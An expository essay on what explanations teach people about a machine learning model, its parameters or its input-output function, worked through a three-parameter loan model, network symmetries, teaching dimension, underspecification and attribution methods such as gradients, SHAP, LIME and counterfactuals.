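# What People Learn About a Machine Learning Model from Explanations: Its Parameters or Its Input-Output Behaviour

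## Two descriptions of a trained model, and what people need to know about it

A machine learning model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an output, such as "cat" or "approve". Programmers choose the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure sets the numbers in it using examples. Doctors, judges and lenders use such models for predictions, but they often cannot tell why a model gave a particular output. Researchers have therefore developed many kinds of explanation, hoping to help people understand the models better.

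We can describe a trained model by its *parameters*, the numbers set during training, usually written θ. We can also describe it by its *input-output function*, g, which pairs every possible input with an output but leaves out how the program gets from one to the other. Both descriptions exist for any model, from a formula with three numbers to a neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic units and may have billions of parameters. In networks of that size, the outputs are far easier to observe than the parameters are to understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it.

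A successful explanation teaches a person something new about the model. Is this knowledge closer to the model's parameters or to the function it computes? Which of the two helps a person more to predict the model's next output, or to notice that an output is wrong?

### A model with three parameters

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a model that looks at two facts about each applicant, income and debt, both rescaled to small numbers. The model approves the loan if

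3·income − 2·debt − 1 > 0

and rejects it otherwise. Its parameters are 3, −2 and −1. Each unit of income adds three points to an applicant's score, each unit of debt takes two points off, and the −1 means that income and debt together must come to more than one point. Training arrived at these values by adjusting them until the outputs fitted the bank's records of past borrowers about as well as a formula of this shape could.

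The model's answers alone describe its function, without the formula. Each possible applicant can be drawn as a point on a chart, with income running across and debt running up. The model approves applicants below the line debt = 1.5·income − 0.5 and rejects those on or above it. This line is the *model decision boundary*. Somebody who knows the line and which side means approval can give the model's answer for any applicant without having seen the numbers 3, −2 and −1.

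Suppose that borrowers in fact repay if their income is greater than their debt, and default otherwise. The true dividing line, debt = income, is the *task decision boundary*, f. The model's line is close to it but has a different slope, so the model misclassifies some applicants.

| Applicant (income, debt) | Score | Model's output | What the borrower would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | approve | repay |
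| (2, 2.2) | 0.6 | approve | default |
| (0.4, 0.3) | −0.4 | reject | repay |
| (0.5, 1) | −1.5 | reject | default |

The two lines cross where income and debt both equal 1. To the right of that point, the model is too lenient. At an income of 2, it approves everyone who owes less than 2.5, although anyone who owes 2 or more will default. To the left, it is too strict. At an income of 0.4, it rejects everyone who owes 0.1 or more, including many who would have repaid. The *model error*, z, is the set of all applicants between the two lines.

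A loan officer who has studied and understood this model might know something like the numbers 3, −2 and −1, or something like the dividing line. If the officer's knowledge is complete, the difference hardly matters in practice. With a little algebra, the officer can work out the line from the numbers, or the numbers from the line, except for their overall scale, since 6, −4 and −2 give the same line.

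But complete knowledge is rare, and incomplete knowledge of the two kinds leads to different mistakes. An officer who remembers the weights 3 and −2 but has forgotten the −1 will wrongly expect the model to approve the applicant at (0.4, 0.3), because 1.2 is more than 0.6. A second officer remembers no weights, only that the model approved (2, 2.2) and rejected (0.4, 0.3), and judges each new applicant by the more similar of these two cases. This officer expects the model to approve somebody with an income of 3 and a debt of 5, who is closer to the approved case. The model rejects this person with a score of −2, as the first officer would have predicted.

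While studying the model, the officers saw an *explanation* of it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human, but says that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". In practice, the word covers almost anything people look at to understand a model. For the rejected applicant at (0.4, 0.3), the bank could print the three parameters. It could report that income added 1.2 points and debt subtracted 0.6, which is a *feature attribution* (a score for each part of the input). Or it could tell the applicant that with an income of 0.6 and the same debt the answer would have been yes, which is a *counterfactual explanation* (a changed input that gets a different output).

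### Understanding as agreement between functions

The most careful attempt to state what there is to understand comes from Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They went through 32 papers that report experiments in which people received explanations of a model and then took some measurable test. Every measure they found concerned one of three objects: the task decision boundary f, the model decision boundary g, or the model error z. All three are functions of the input x, and they define the last one from the other two, so that z(x) is 1 where f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 where they agree. (They say "boundary" for the whole function, and for a yes-or-no model little is lost by this, since the line and its two sides fix every answer.)

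A person has a version of each object in mind, which Chen and colleagues write as f^H, g^H and z^H, with H for human. A loan officer's g^H might be "the model approves people who earn clearly more than they owe". That would be right about the applicant at (2, 1) but wrong about the one at (2, 2.2). The more often g^H gives the same answer as g, the better the officer understands the model, and the officer understands it perfectly if the two always agree. Since these versions exist only in a person's head, an experimenter can learn about them only by asking the person for answers about particular inputs.

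It helps to keep the objects apart because different people want to know different ones. According to Chen and colleagues, a loan officer mainly wants to know f, because the officer cares most about who will repay. Applicants may care more about g, and most about z, because an error gives them grounds for appeal. Developers look for z so that they can change g, and auditors check both against the law. Knowing one object may reveal little about another. In the loan model, an officer who knows the parameters 3, −2 and −1 can compute every score correctly and still not know that the applicant at (2, 2.2) will default. Predicting that default requires some knowledge of borrowers, a point that Chen and colleagues state as a theorem about explanations that come from the model alone.

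This scheme has no separate category for parameters. Chen and colleagues count knowledge of the mechanism behind a prediction, such as which features matter most, as knowledge of the model decision boundary. For example, they treat a question from one experiment in their collection, which asked people to pick the most and least influential feature from a list, as a coarse inquiry into the boundary's properties. This seems reasonable for the loan model, where "income counts for more than debt" describes both the weights and the slope of the line.

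The drawback is that this definition of understanding does not distinguish knowing a model's parameters from knowing its function. Someone who has memorised the three numbers has exactly the same g^H as someone who has memorised the line, so a finding that explanations improve g^H does not show which of the two people have learned. This hardly matters for a network with billions of weights, since nobody could hold all of them in mind, but it matters more for a model with three or ten parameters.

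### Knowing what a model does and knowing how it works

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three things that people may mean when they call a model transparent, and two of them involve the parameters of the finished model. *Simulatability* means that a person can contemplate the entire model at once or, more concretely, can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation by itself. The third, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it is sure to arrive at a single solution. The loan model is both simulatable and decomposable, because anyone can work out 3·2 − 2·2.2 − 1 on paper and each number has a plain meaning.

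A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. In a linear model with ten thousand well-labelled features, each part makes sense on its own, but nobody could run the model in their head. Lipton concludes from such cases that linear models are not interpretable by nature. How the parameters are displayed also affects what people can learn from them. The Gradient's introductory essay *Interpretability in Machine Learning* describes a linear model that learns to recognise handwritten digits, with one weight for every pixel. The weights are unintelligible as a list, but when the same weights are arranged in the shape of the image and coloured by size, those for the digit 0 show a ring with a blank middle. A person could therefore know a model's parameters as a picture without being able to quote any of them.

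Lipton also warns against trusting weights just because they look intuitive. The weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, accepts this but replies that it concerns a different kind of understanding. A weight that misleads people about flu is still a fact about the model, and one can understand a model well without learning anything true about the world from it. This reply seems right, and it matches the separation of g from f.

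Räz wants to explain how people grasp the function that a model computes, and he discusses the model's inner workings only where they help with that. Linear models do well by this standard because their parameters translate directly into behaviour. For example, raising an applicant's debt by one unit lowers the score by two points, whoever the applicant is and whatever the score was before. A person who learns how the score responds at one point therefore knows how it responds everywhere. In this special case, knowing the parameters is a very efficient way of knowing the function, but Räz notes that the parameters of deep neural networks don't translate into behaviour so straightforwardly.

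In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) makes a similar distinction, based on the vision scientist David Marr's argument that one can study any information-processing system at several levels. Zednik's example is a system that assesses loan applicants. The question of *what* the system does concerns its input-output function, which is the risk value it produces for each combination of income, date of birth and address. The question of *how* it does this concerns the steps in between. A third question, *why*, concerns the match between the system's behaviour and the facts about real borrowers, which is roughly the relation between g and f.

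According to Zednik, bank tellers who type in the data need the answer to the first question. Managers, auditors and applicants mostly need to know why, which they can learn from facts about borrowers. Only engineers have to look inside the model, and Zednik thinks individual parameter values would rarely be much use even to them. A complicated loan model probably combines its inputs into categories, perhaps something like "foolhardy", and an engineer who wants to fix the model would gain more from finding those categories than from reading connection weights.

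*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) gives a stronger argument against equating the parameters with the mechanism, aimed partly at Lipton's idea of stepping through the calculation. A model may have one input that is easy to follow, for example because it immediately produces an error message, and following it would teach a person almost nothing about the rest of the model. Creel allows that Lipton may have meant every path through the model, but neural networks remain a problem on this reading too. Given the weights and an image, a patient person could trace the response of each of thousands of units and arrive at the network's classification. They would have used every parameter correctly and still not know why the network classifies images successfully, or what each unit contributed.

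Creel calls what is missing in that case *functional transparency*, which is easily confused with Räz's *functional interpretability*. Creel's term means knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Räz's means knowledge of the input-output function itself. In the loan example, a person has Räz's kind of understanding if they can tell which applicants get loans, and Creel's if they know that the program adds up weighted points and compares the total with a threshold. A person can have one without the other for a network, though this is hard for a model as small as the loan program, and the raw numbers in a network's θ may provide neither.

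On Zednik's account, few people need a model's parameters for their own sake, and Chen and colleagues' list of who wants what does not include parameters either. This leaves open the form in which people remember what they do need. The applicant at (0.4, 0.3) wants to know what would turn the rejection into an approval, which is a fact about the function. Somebody who remembers the weights can work out that an income just above 0.53 or a debt below 0.1 would be enough, and somebody who remembers the line can read the same two figures off a chart.

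### Prediction as a test of understanding

Experimenters usually test what a person has understood by asking them to make predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two standard forms of this test. In one of them, *forward simulation*, a person gets an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The right answer for the applicant at (2, 2.2) is "approve". An officer who replies "reject, because this person will default" is right about f but fails the test, which is about g.

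*Counterfactual simulation* starts from a case that the person has already seen. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person has the input, the output and an explanation, and must find a change that would produce some other output. Most later work turns the task around, so that the experimenter makes the change and the person predicts the result, which is how *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines it. An officer who knows that the model approved (2, 2.2) might have to guess what happens if the debt rises to 2.6. (It rejects: 6 − 5.2 − 1 is −0.2.)

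People can pass these tests without understanding anything about the model, for example by finding the answer in the explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) points out that LIME, a popular method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it, displays a predicted probability, which nearly reveals the output the person is asked to predict.

People can also pass the test by knowing the subject. Someone who has never heard of the bank's model, but knows that borrowers repay when income exceeds debt, will predict its output correctly for every applicant outside the two wedges. If few of the test cases fall inside them, this person will score very well on a test of g while knowing only f. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found what looks like the same effect in experiments that used language models in place of human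 participants. The model under study had got half of their test items wrong, so a participant who always gave the true answer would score 0.5. Yet on several datasets the language models scored above 0.7 when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Adding explanations changed their predictions only a little.

The participants were language models, so the result does not automatically apply to people, but the test would have the same weakness for anyone who knows the subject. Poché and colleagues recommend adding items that the model gets wrong. In the loan example, this would mean picking applicants from inside the wedges, where a person who relies on f alone gets every answer wrong.

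Even a perfectly designed test of this kind can measure only knowledge of the function, because the answer key consists of inputs and the model's outputs for them, and any two programs with the same g have the same key. The bank could replace its formula with one that adds 0.5 to the debt, divides by the income and approves if the result is under 1.5. The decisions would be identical for anybody with a positive income, so no set of predictions could reveal which formula was running. Prediction would reveal the mechanism if models with the same outputs always reasoned in the same way. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) identifies this as an assumption that researchers often make without stating it, and the two loan formulas are a counterexample.

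*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses two terms for the difference. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match the model's own. Explanatory faithfulness can be checked only by examining the model's internals and comparing the steps.

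The same limit applies to the person taking the test. A correct prediction shows that their g^H agrees with g at that input, but not whether they multiplied weights, pictured a line or recalled a similar case. Wrong predictions can be more informative. Suppose the two forgetful loan officers are tested on the applicants (0.4, 0.3) and (3, 5). The one who forgot the −1 gets the first applicant wrong, and the one who relies on remembered cases gets the second wrong. Each scores one out of two, so an experimenter who records only the scores will conclude that they understand the model equally well.

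## How far parameters and input-output behaviour determine each other

The loan model's parameters and formula together fully determine its behaviour. With the parameters 3, −2 and −1, the formula gives each applicant one score, and so one answer. But someone who knew the answer for every possible applicant still could not tell whether the bank's program contains 3, −2 and −1 or some other numbers, and someone who knew only the answers for past applicants could tell much less.

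### Different numbers, same answers

Doubling the loan model's parameters to 6, −4 and −2 leaves the line unchanged, because every score doubles but none changes sign. Multiplying the parameters by any other positive number also leaves the line unchanged. Two models with different parameters are *functionally equivalent* if they give the same output for every input, so the loan model has infinitely many equivalents.

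Whether the two programs behave the same depends on what counts as the output, though. Suppose the program also reported a probability of repayment, computed from the score s by the common formula 1/(1 + e^−s). Doubling the parameters raises the score of the applicant at (2, 2.2) from 0.6 to 1.2, so the reported probability would rise from 65% to 77%. The two programs would still make the same decisions, but they would report different probabilities for almost every applicant.

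Neural networks have more ways to keep their function while their parameters change. Much of the research concerns *ReLU networks*. Each hidden unit in such a network (a unit between input and output) adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. A network with two hidden units can compute the loan score:

h₁ = max(0, 3·income − 2·debt − 1)

h₂ = max(0, −3·income + 2·debt + 1)

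score = h₁ − h₂

For approved applicants only h₁ is above zero, for rejected ones only h₂ can be, and their difference always equals the old score. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes two operations that never change the function of such a network. The first is reordering the hidden units in a layer while keeping each unit's weights attached to it. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. The second is multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. In the small loan network, h₁ could use 30, −20 and −10 if the last line used only a tenth of h₁.

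Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow even more changes to the parameters that leave the output the same. In their attention layers, two matrices of weights affect the result only through their product. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) points out that one can therefore multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the other. So a single number from either matrix means little by itself.

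### Working back from the function to the parameters

How much of θ somebody could recover from complete knowledge of g depends on whether g gives scores or only decisions. If the loan program shows its scores, three applicants are enough to recover all of θ. An applicant with no income and no debt scores −1, which is the constant. One with an income of 1 and no debt scores 2, so the weight of income is 3. One with no income and a debt of 1 scores −3, so the weight of debt is −2. If the program shows only its decisions, somebody can locate the line between approvals and refusals more and more closely by testing more applicants, but can never learn the scale of the parameters.

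A ReLU network's function often determines its parameters nearly as fully. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every network shape with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of parameter settings that the function determines completely, apart from reordering and rescaling. It also shows that the number of independent ways the function can vary equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Networks shaped like the small loan network have two hidden units and nine parameters (six going into the hidden units, two coming out, and a final constant, which is 0 in the loan network), so their functions can vary in seven independent ways.

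This theorem doesn't cover every setting, and the loan network is an exception. Replacing the constants −1 and 1 inside its two units with 4 and −4, and subtracting 5 from the final score, leaves every applicant's score unchanged, although no reordering or rescaling turns the old numbers into the new ones. This works because the two units switch on and off along the same line, and the bends they add to the function cancel out wherever that line is. According to Zhao and colleagues, Petzka and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for networks with one hidden layer, only this special case allows changes beyond reordering and rescaling that preserve the function. Grillo and Montúfar constructed deeper networks that allow such changes even though no unit is superfluous.

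Researchers have turned the theory into working attacks. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) summarises a series of algorithms that reconstruct an unknown ReLU network by querying it. The algorithms find the inputs at which a unit switches on or off, where the network's function bends, and calculate the weights from these bends. So a network's behaviour can determine its parameters, up to reordering and rescaling, but recovering them takes precise queries at well-chosen points, which provide far more information than the handful of predictions a person might look at.

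### How many examples it takes to teach the line or the numbers

People often explain a model with a few examples chosen to show what it does. A theory of ideal teaching covers this case. It defines the *teaching dimension* of a model as the size of the smallest set of examples from which a particular learner will learn that model. The teacher knows the model and the learner's method, and may invent any examples.

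Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, calculated the smallest number of examples needed to teach a learner either the exact parameters or only the correct decision boundary, which any positive multiple of the parameters also gives. Their learners minimise the errors on the examples plus a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The learners are ridge regression, support vector machines and logistic regression. Ridge regression learns to predict numbers and counts squared errors. A support vector machine learns yes-or-no answers and counts an error unless the score is at least 1 on the correct side of zero. Logistic regression learns probabilities.

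| Teaching goal | Ridge regression | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parameters, model without a constant | 1 | ⌈λ‖w‖²⌉ | ⌈λ‖w‖²/0.2785⌉ |
| Boundary, model without a constant | – | 1 | 1 |
| Exact parameters, model with a constant | 2 | 2⌈λ‖w‖²/2⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w‖²/0.557⌉ |
| Boundary, model with a constant | – | 2 | 2 |

The half-brackets mean rounding up. For support vector machines and logistic regression with a constant, the number for exact parameters may be one too high, a question Liu and Zhu left open. Ridge regression has no entry for the boundary because it doesn't sort inputs into classes.

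The loan model has a constant, and its ‖w‖² is 9 + 4 = 13. With λ = 1, a support vector machine needs 14 examples, or possibly 13, to learn exactly the weights 3 and −2 and the constant −1. The recipe uses seven copies of an approved applicant at (2, 2), whose score is 1, and seven copies of a rejected applicant at about (1.54, 2.31), whose score is −1.

The copies keep the learner from choosing smaller parameters. With the target parameters, the learner makes no errors and has a penalty of 6.5. Shrinking all the parameters by 10% lowers the penalty by about 1.24, but leaves every example 0.1 short of the required score. Across fourteen examples, these shortfalls add 1.4, which is more than the reduction in the penalty, so shrinking doesn't help. With only twelve examples they would add 1.2, and the learner would choose smaller parameters.

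Two examples are enough to teach the boundary, for instance an approved applicant at (3, 0.75) and a rejected one at (0, 2.75). The learner then arrives at roughly 0.46, −0.31 and −0.15, which are the bank's parameters scaled down and give the bank's decision for every applicant. The twelve additional examples in the longer lesson therefore only fix the scale of the parameters, without changing any loan decision.

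It would be easy to read too much into this. If λ is 0.1, two examples teach the exact parameters as well, so the extra cost comes from the learner's taste for small weights. It also depends on what the examples show. Ridge regression sees numerical scores and can learn the three parameters from two applicants, one at (3, 0) with a score of 9 and one at (0, 2) with a score of −6. (The true scores are 8 and −5. The teacher has to exaggerate because the learner shrinks what it hears.)

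The two-example lesson also depends on how the learner chooses a line, since a support vector machine always puts it as far as possible from both examples. A learner that only keeps every line consistent with its examples will never narrow them down to one, however many examples it gets. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied a learner with no preference for small weights and found that the number of examples needed to teach it a boundary grows in proportion to the number of features. For one common family of curved boundaries, no finite set of examples teaches the exact boundary, though a finite set can get the learner close. We therefore need to know how people generalise from examples before we can use the theory to tell whether they learn a boundary more easily than its parameters.

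### Agreement on past cases

Suppose that every past applicant at the bank had a debt of exactly half their income. For these people, the score 3·income − 2·debt − 1 equals 2·income − 1. A model with the parameters 2, 0 and −1, in which debt has no effect, gives each of them the same score. So does a model with the parameters 1, 2 and −1, in which more debt raises the score. More records of the same kind would not distinguish the three models. But if somebody applies with an income of 2 and a debt of 2.6, the bank's model rejects them with a score of −0.2, while the other two approve them with scores of 3 and 6.2.

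This problem is usually called *underspecification*, as in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The available data do not single out one model, and models that perform equally well on them can give different outputs on new inputs. Developers often compare models by accuracy alone, which is an even weaker test than agreement on every past case. Two yes-or-no models that are each wrong 5% of the time may be wrong about different people, so they can disagree on as many as 10% of cases.

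Large networks can also have different parameters that produce the same outputs. Zhao and colleagues describe some parameter changes that preserve the whole function and others that preserve the output for a particular batch of inputs, without guaranteeing the same for other inputs. For a single input, in many networks with one hidden layer, one can transform the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and then adjust the second layer to restore the output. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) automated the search for symmetries that may depend on the data in this way, and found some in pretrained transformers.

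People who learn about a model from its predictions, like the bank with its records, have seen only a sample of g, and several functions may fit that sample. For a small model, showing the parameters has a clear advantage in this respect, because anybody who reads "−2" next to "debt" can rule out both rival models without seeing an applicant with unusually high debts.

### The same answers by different procedures

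One program can add up points while another divides debt by income, and the two may still make identical loan decisions. But a programmer wrote those two formulas on purpose. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that training produces such pairs by itself. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, which is like telling the time on a clock with 59 hours. (On an ordinary clock, 10 + 3 = 1.)

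The networks represent each number as a point on a circle. In the procedure called the Clock, the network adds two angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, and the total of 390° points in the same direction as 30°, where the 1 is. In the Pizza procedure, the network takes the midpoint between the two points instead, which lies inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on a single line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by checking which "slice" of the circle the midpoint falls into. For inputs a and b, the procedures give each candidate answer c these scores, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

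Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The correct sum gets the highest score in both the Clock and Pizza formulas, but the Pizza formula has an extra factor that shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle and reaches zero when they are opposite each other. For example, on a circle of 12 numbers, the pair 1 and 7 and the pair 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza formula cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10, using that circle alone. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

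Part of their evidence came from the scores for the correct answers, which depended heavily on a − b in one network but not in the other. A person could have noticed this pattern from the scores, but not from the final sums alone. As with the loan probabilities, the models have the same function only if the answer alone counts as output.

Later work has undermined the example. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both procedures are versions of one more abstract algorithm, which combines several rough clues about the remainder until only one answer fits. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published. The network previously identified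 as a Clock contained the same disc of midpoints as the Pizza network. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

That seems to settle the question for these networks, but not in general. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that receives the two numbers side by side, and it arranged them on the surface of a doughnut. They count this as the same family of solutions because flattening the doughnut gives the disc. Whether these are one procedure or two depends on how much detail a description of a procedure should include.

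Some image-generating networks take a pixel's position and return its colour, so the picture displays the network's entire function. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) discusses one that generates an image of a skull and represents the skull's symmetry internally. Networks conventionally trained to produce the same image usually end up with two unrelated yet entangled pathways for the skull's two sides. The difference is visible only when someone changes the weights and looks at how the picture distorts.

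Even complete access to a network's parameters may not be enough to determine which procedure it follows. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network that computes XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every part of it. They found 85 sub-networks that could each compute XOR alone, and each of these had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. They also tested whether two different logical formulas for XOR could predict the effects of interventions on the network's internal states, and both did so perfectly.

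Networks this small are a poor guide to large ones, and the number of interpretations fell when a network had to learn several functions at once. But even if a person knew every parameter of the XOR network and all four of its outputs, there might be no single correct account of how it works.

### Measuring how close a person is to the model

Suppose three people have studied the loan model and each can write down their own version of its formula. An experimenter could compare the parameters using ordinary distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences), or compare decisions by estimating the probability that g(x) ≠ g^H(x) for an applicant x. The second measure requires choosing a population of applicants. In the table, the "usual" applicants have incomes spread evenly from 0 to 3 and debts of half their income, like the bank's past customers. For the "mixed" applicants, income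 and debt each vary evenly and independently from 0 to 3.

| The person's version | Distance from 3, −2, −1 | Wrong about usual applicants | Wrong about mixed applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, −4, −2 | 3.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 3, −2, 0 | 1.0 | 17% | 11% |
| 2, 0, −1 | 2.2 | 0% | 28% |

Measured by distance, the person with the doubled numbers understands the model worst, yet this person never makes a mistake. The experimenter could fix this by comparing only the ratios of the parameters, which would also suit how people tend to talk about weights, for instance when they say that income counts for 60% and debt for 40%. For neural networks, the experimenter would also have to undo reordering and rescaling, and might still miss less obvious ways to change the parameters without changing the outputs.

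But testing people only on ratios can also overstate how well they know the model. The person who forgot the constant has the ratio of income to debt exactly right and would do perfectly in an experiment that asked only about relative importance, but they are wrong about one mixed applicant in nine. How much a small error in the parameters matters depends on how many applicants are close to the line, which can't be worked out from the parameters alone.

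If a test compares decisions only on the usual applicants, the person who ignores debt will get every answer right, however long the test is. Mixed applicants expose the mistake, but an experimenter has to think of including them. It also isn't obvious that they are always the right choice, because a loan officer who will only ever meet the usual applicants loses nothing by believing that debt is irrelevant. The same belief would matter to an auditor reporting on how the bank treats people in debt, who would get the most important fact wrong.

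## What feature weights, counterfactuals, rules and examples reveal about a model

People who want to understand the bank's model can rarely examine all its decisions. More often, they see an explanation of a single case, such as the rejected applicant at (0.4, 0.3). To find an upper limit on what each kind of explanation can teach, we can consider an ideal learner who knows that the score is a weighted sum plus a constant, remembers every number and draws every conclusion that follows. Real people learn less than this.

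Explanations also differ in whether they depend on the parameters θ or only on the function g. A program may have to read a network's parameters to compute an explanation that would be the same for every network with the same function. People can't learn anything about the network from such an explanation beyond its function, even if the explanation seems to show the network's internals.

### Coefficients and gradients

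The bank could print the coefficients 3, −2 and −1. This explanation depends on θ, since a program with doubled parameters would make the same decisions but print 6, −4 and −2. An ideal learner who saw the coefficients would have nothing more to find out about the program.

A neural network has no single coefficient for each input, but it does have an *input gradient*, which lists how fast the output changes as each input rises while the others stay fixed:

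∇g(x) = (∂g/∂income, ∂g/∂debt)

The gradient of the loan score is (3, −2) for every applicant. An ideal learner who knows this gradient needs only one applicant's score to work out the constant. For the applicant at (0.4, 0.3), income and debt contribute 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 points, but the score is −0.4, so the constant must be −1.

Software usually computes gradients by working backwards through the parameters, but their values depend only on g. The small ReLU network that computes the loan score with two hidden units also has the gradient (3, −2) for both approved and rejected applicants.

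The gradient depends on which output the program reports. If the program reports the probability p of repayment, the gradient equals the weights multiplied by p(1 − p). At (0.4, 0.3), p is about 40% and the gradient is about (0.72, −0.48), so someone who knows p can recover the weights by dividing by p(1 − p), or about 0.24. If the program reports only approvals and rejections, the gradient is zero everywhere off the line and gives no information about the weights.

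### Scores for each feature

The gradient can be a poor guide to how much each feature contributed to a particular result. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

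Their own method, *integrated gradients*, compares the input x with a baseline b, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight path between them. The attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions always add up to g(x) − g(b), a property known as *completeness*. In the loan model the gradient is the same all along the path, so each attribution is just the weight times the difference from the baseline. With an applicant at (0, 0) as the baseline, income gets 1.2 and debt −0.6. Together they account for the difference between the baseline's score of −1 and this applicant's −0.4.

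*SHAP* divides the credit among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It starts from the baseline, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. With many features there are too many orders to try, so programs estimate the average from samples. The order makes no difference in the loan model, because a unit of income always adds three points.

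The choice of attribution method matters when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, which determines the result, while the Shapley value gives each input half. The researchers call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

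Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how *LIME* fits a simple model around a single text to explain its classification. The program makes 5,000 altered copies by deleting words at random, gets the model's output for each copy, and then chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ(yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

Here zᵢ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words remain in copy i, yᵢ is the model's output for that copy, and πᵢ is a weight that is larger for copies with fewer deletions. The last term penalizes large coefficients but has almost no effect with so many copies.

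The same procedure works for the loan applicant if deleting a feature means setting it to zero. LIME's standard version for tables of numbers sorts the values into ranges instead. The score is −0.4 with both features, 0.2 without the debt, −1.6 without the income and −1 without either. The coefficients that fit these four scores are 1.2 for income and −0.6 for debt, with a constant of −1. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME gives approximately this product of weight and feature value for linear text models too. They also found that its results can depend on how steeply πᵢ falls with the number of deletions. In one restaurant review, changing the steepness changed the coefficient of "came" from negative to positive.

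| Explanation of the score at (0.4, 0.3) | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| LIME, deleting features | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| SHAP, compared with the bank's usual applicants | −3.3 | 0.9 |

The signs in the last row are reversed because SHAP typically compares the applicant with a whole population. The bank's usual applicants average 1.5 for income and 0.75 for debt. Compared with them, this applicant loses 3.3 points for low income and gains 0.9 for low debt. All four rows are correct, but a reader could wrongly take the last one to mean that a higher income lowers the score.

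An ideal learner avoids this mistake by dividing each attribution by the applicant's difference from the baseline, which gives 3 and −2 again. This fails only when the difference is zero. For example, if the baseline is (0, 0), an applicant without debts gets an attribution of 0 for debt, whatever weight the model gives debt. The methods in the table depend on θ only through g, and LIME and SHAP can work from the model's outputs alone.

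### Counterfactuals, rules and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation usually describes the smallest change that would turn the rejection into an approval. A program can find it by trying out many changes, so it needs only the model's decisions. For the loan model, a formula gives the nearest point on the line:

x′ = x − s·w/‖w‖²

where s is the score and w the weights (3, −2). From (0.4, 0.3) this leads to about (0.49, 0.24), and the model approves anyone a tiny step further on.

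An ideal learner can work out the whole boundary from this point. The shortest route to a straight line always meets it at a right angle, so the model's boundary must be the line through (0.49, 0.24) perpendicular to the route from (0.4, 0.3). The learner still can't tell the scale of the weights, because a program with 6, −4 and −2 has the same nearest counterfactual.

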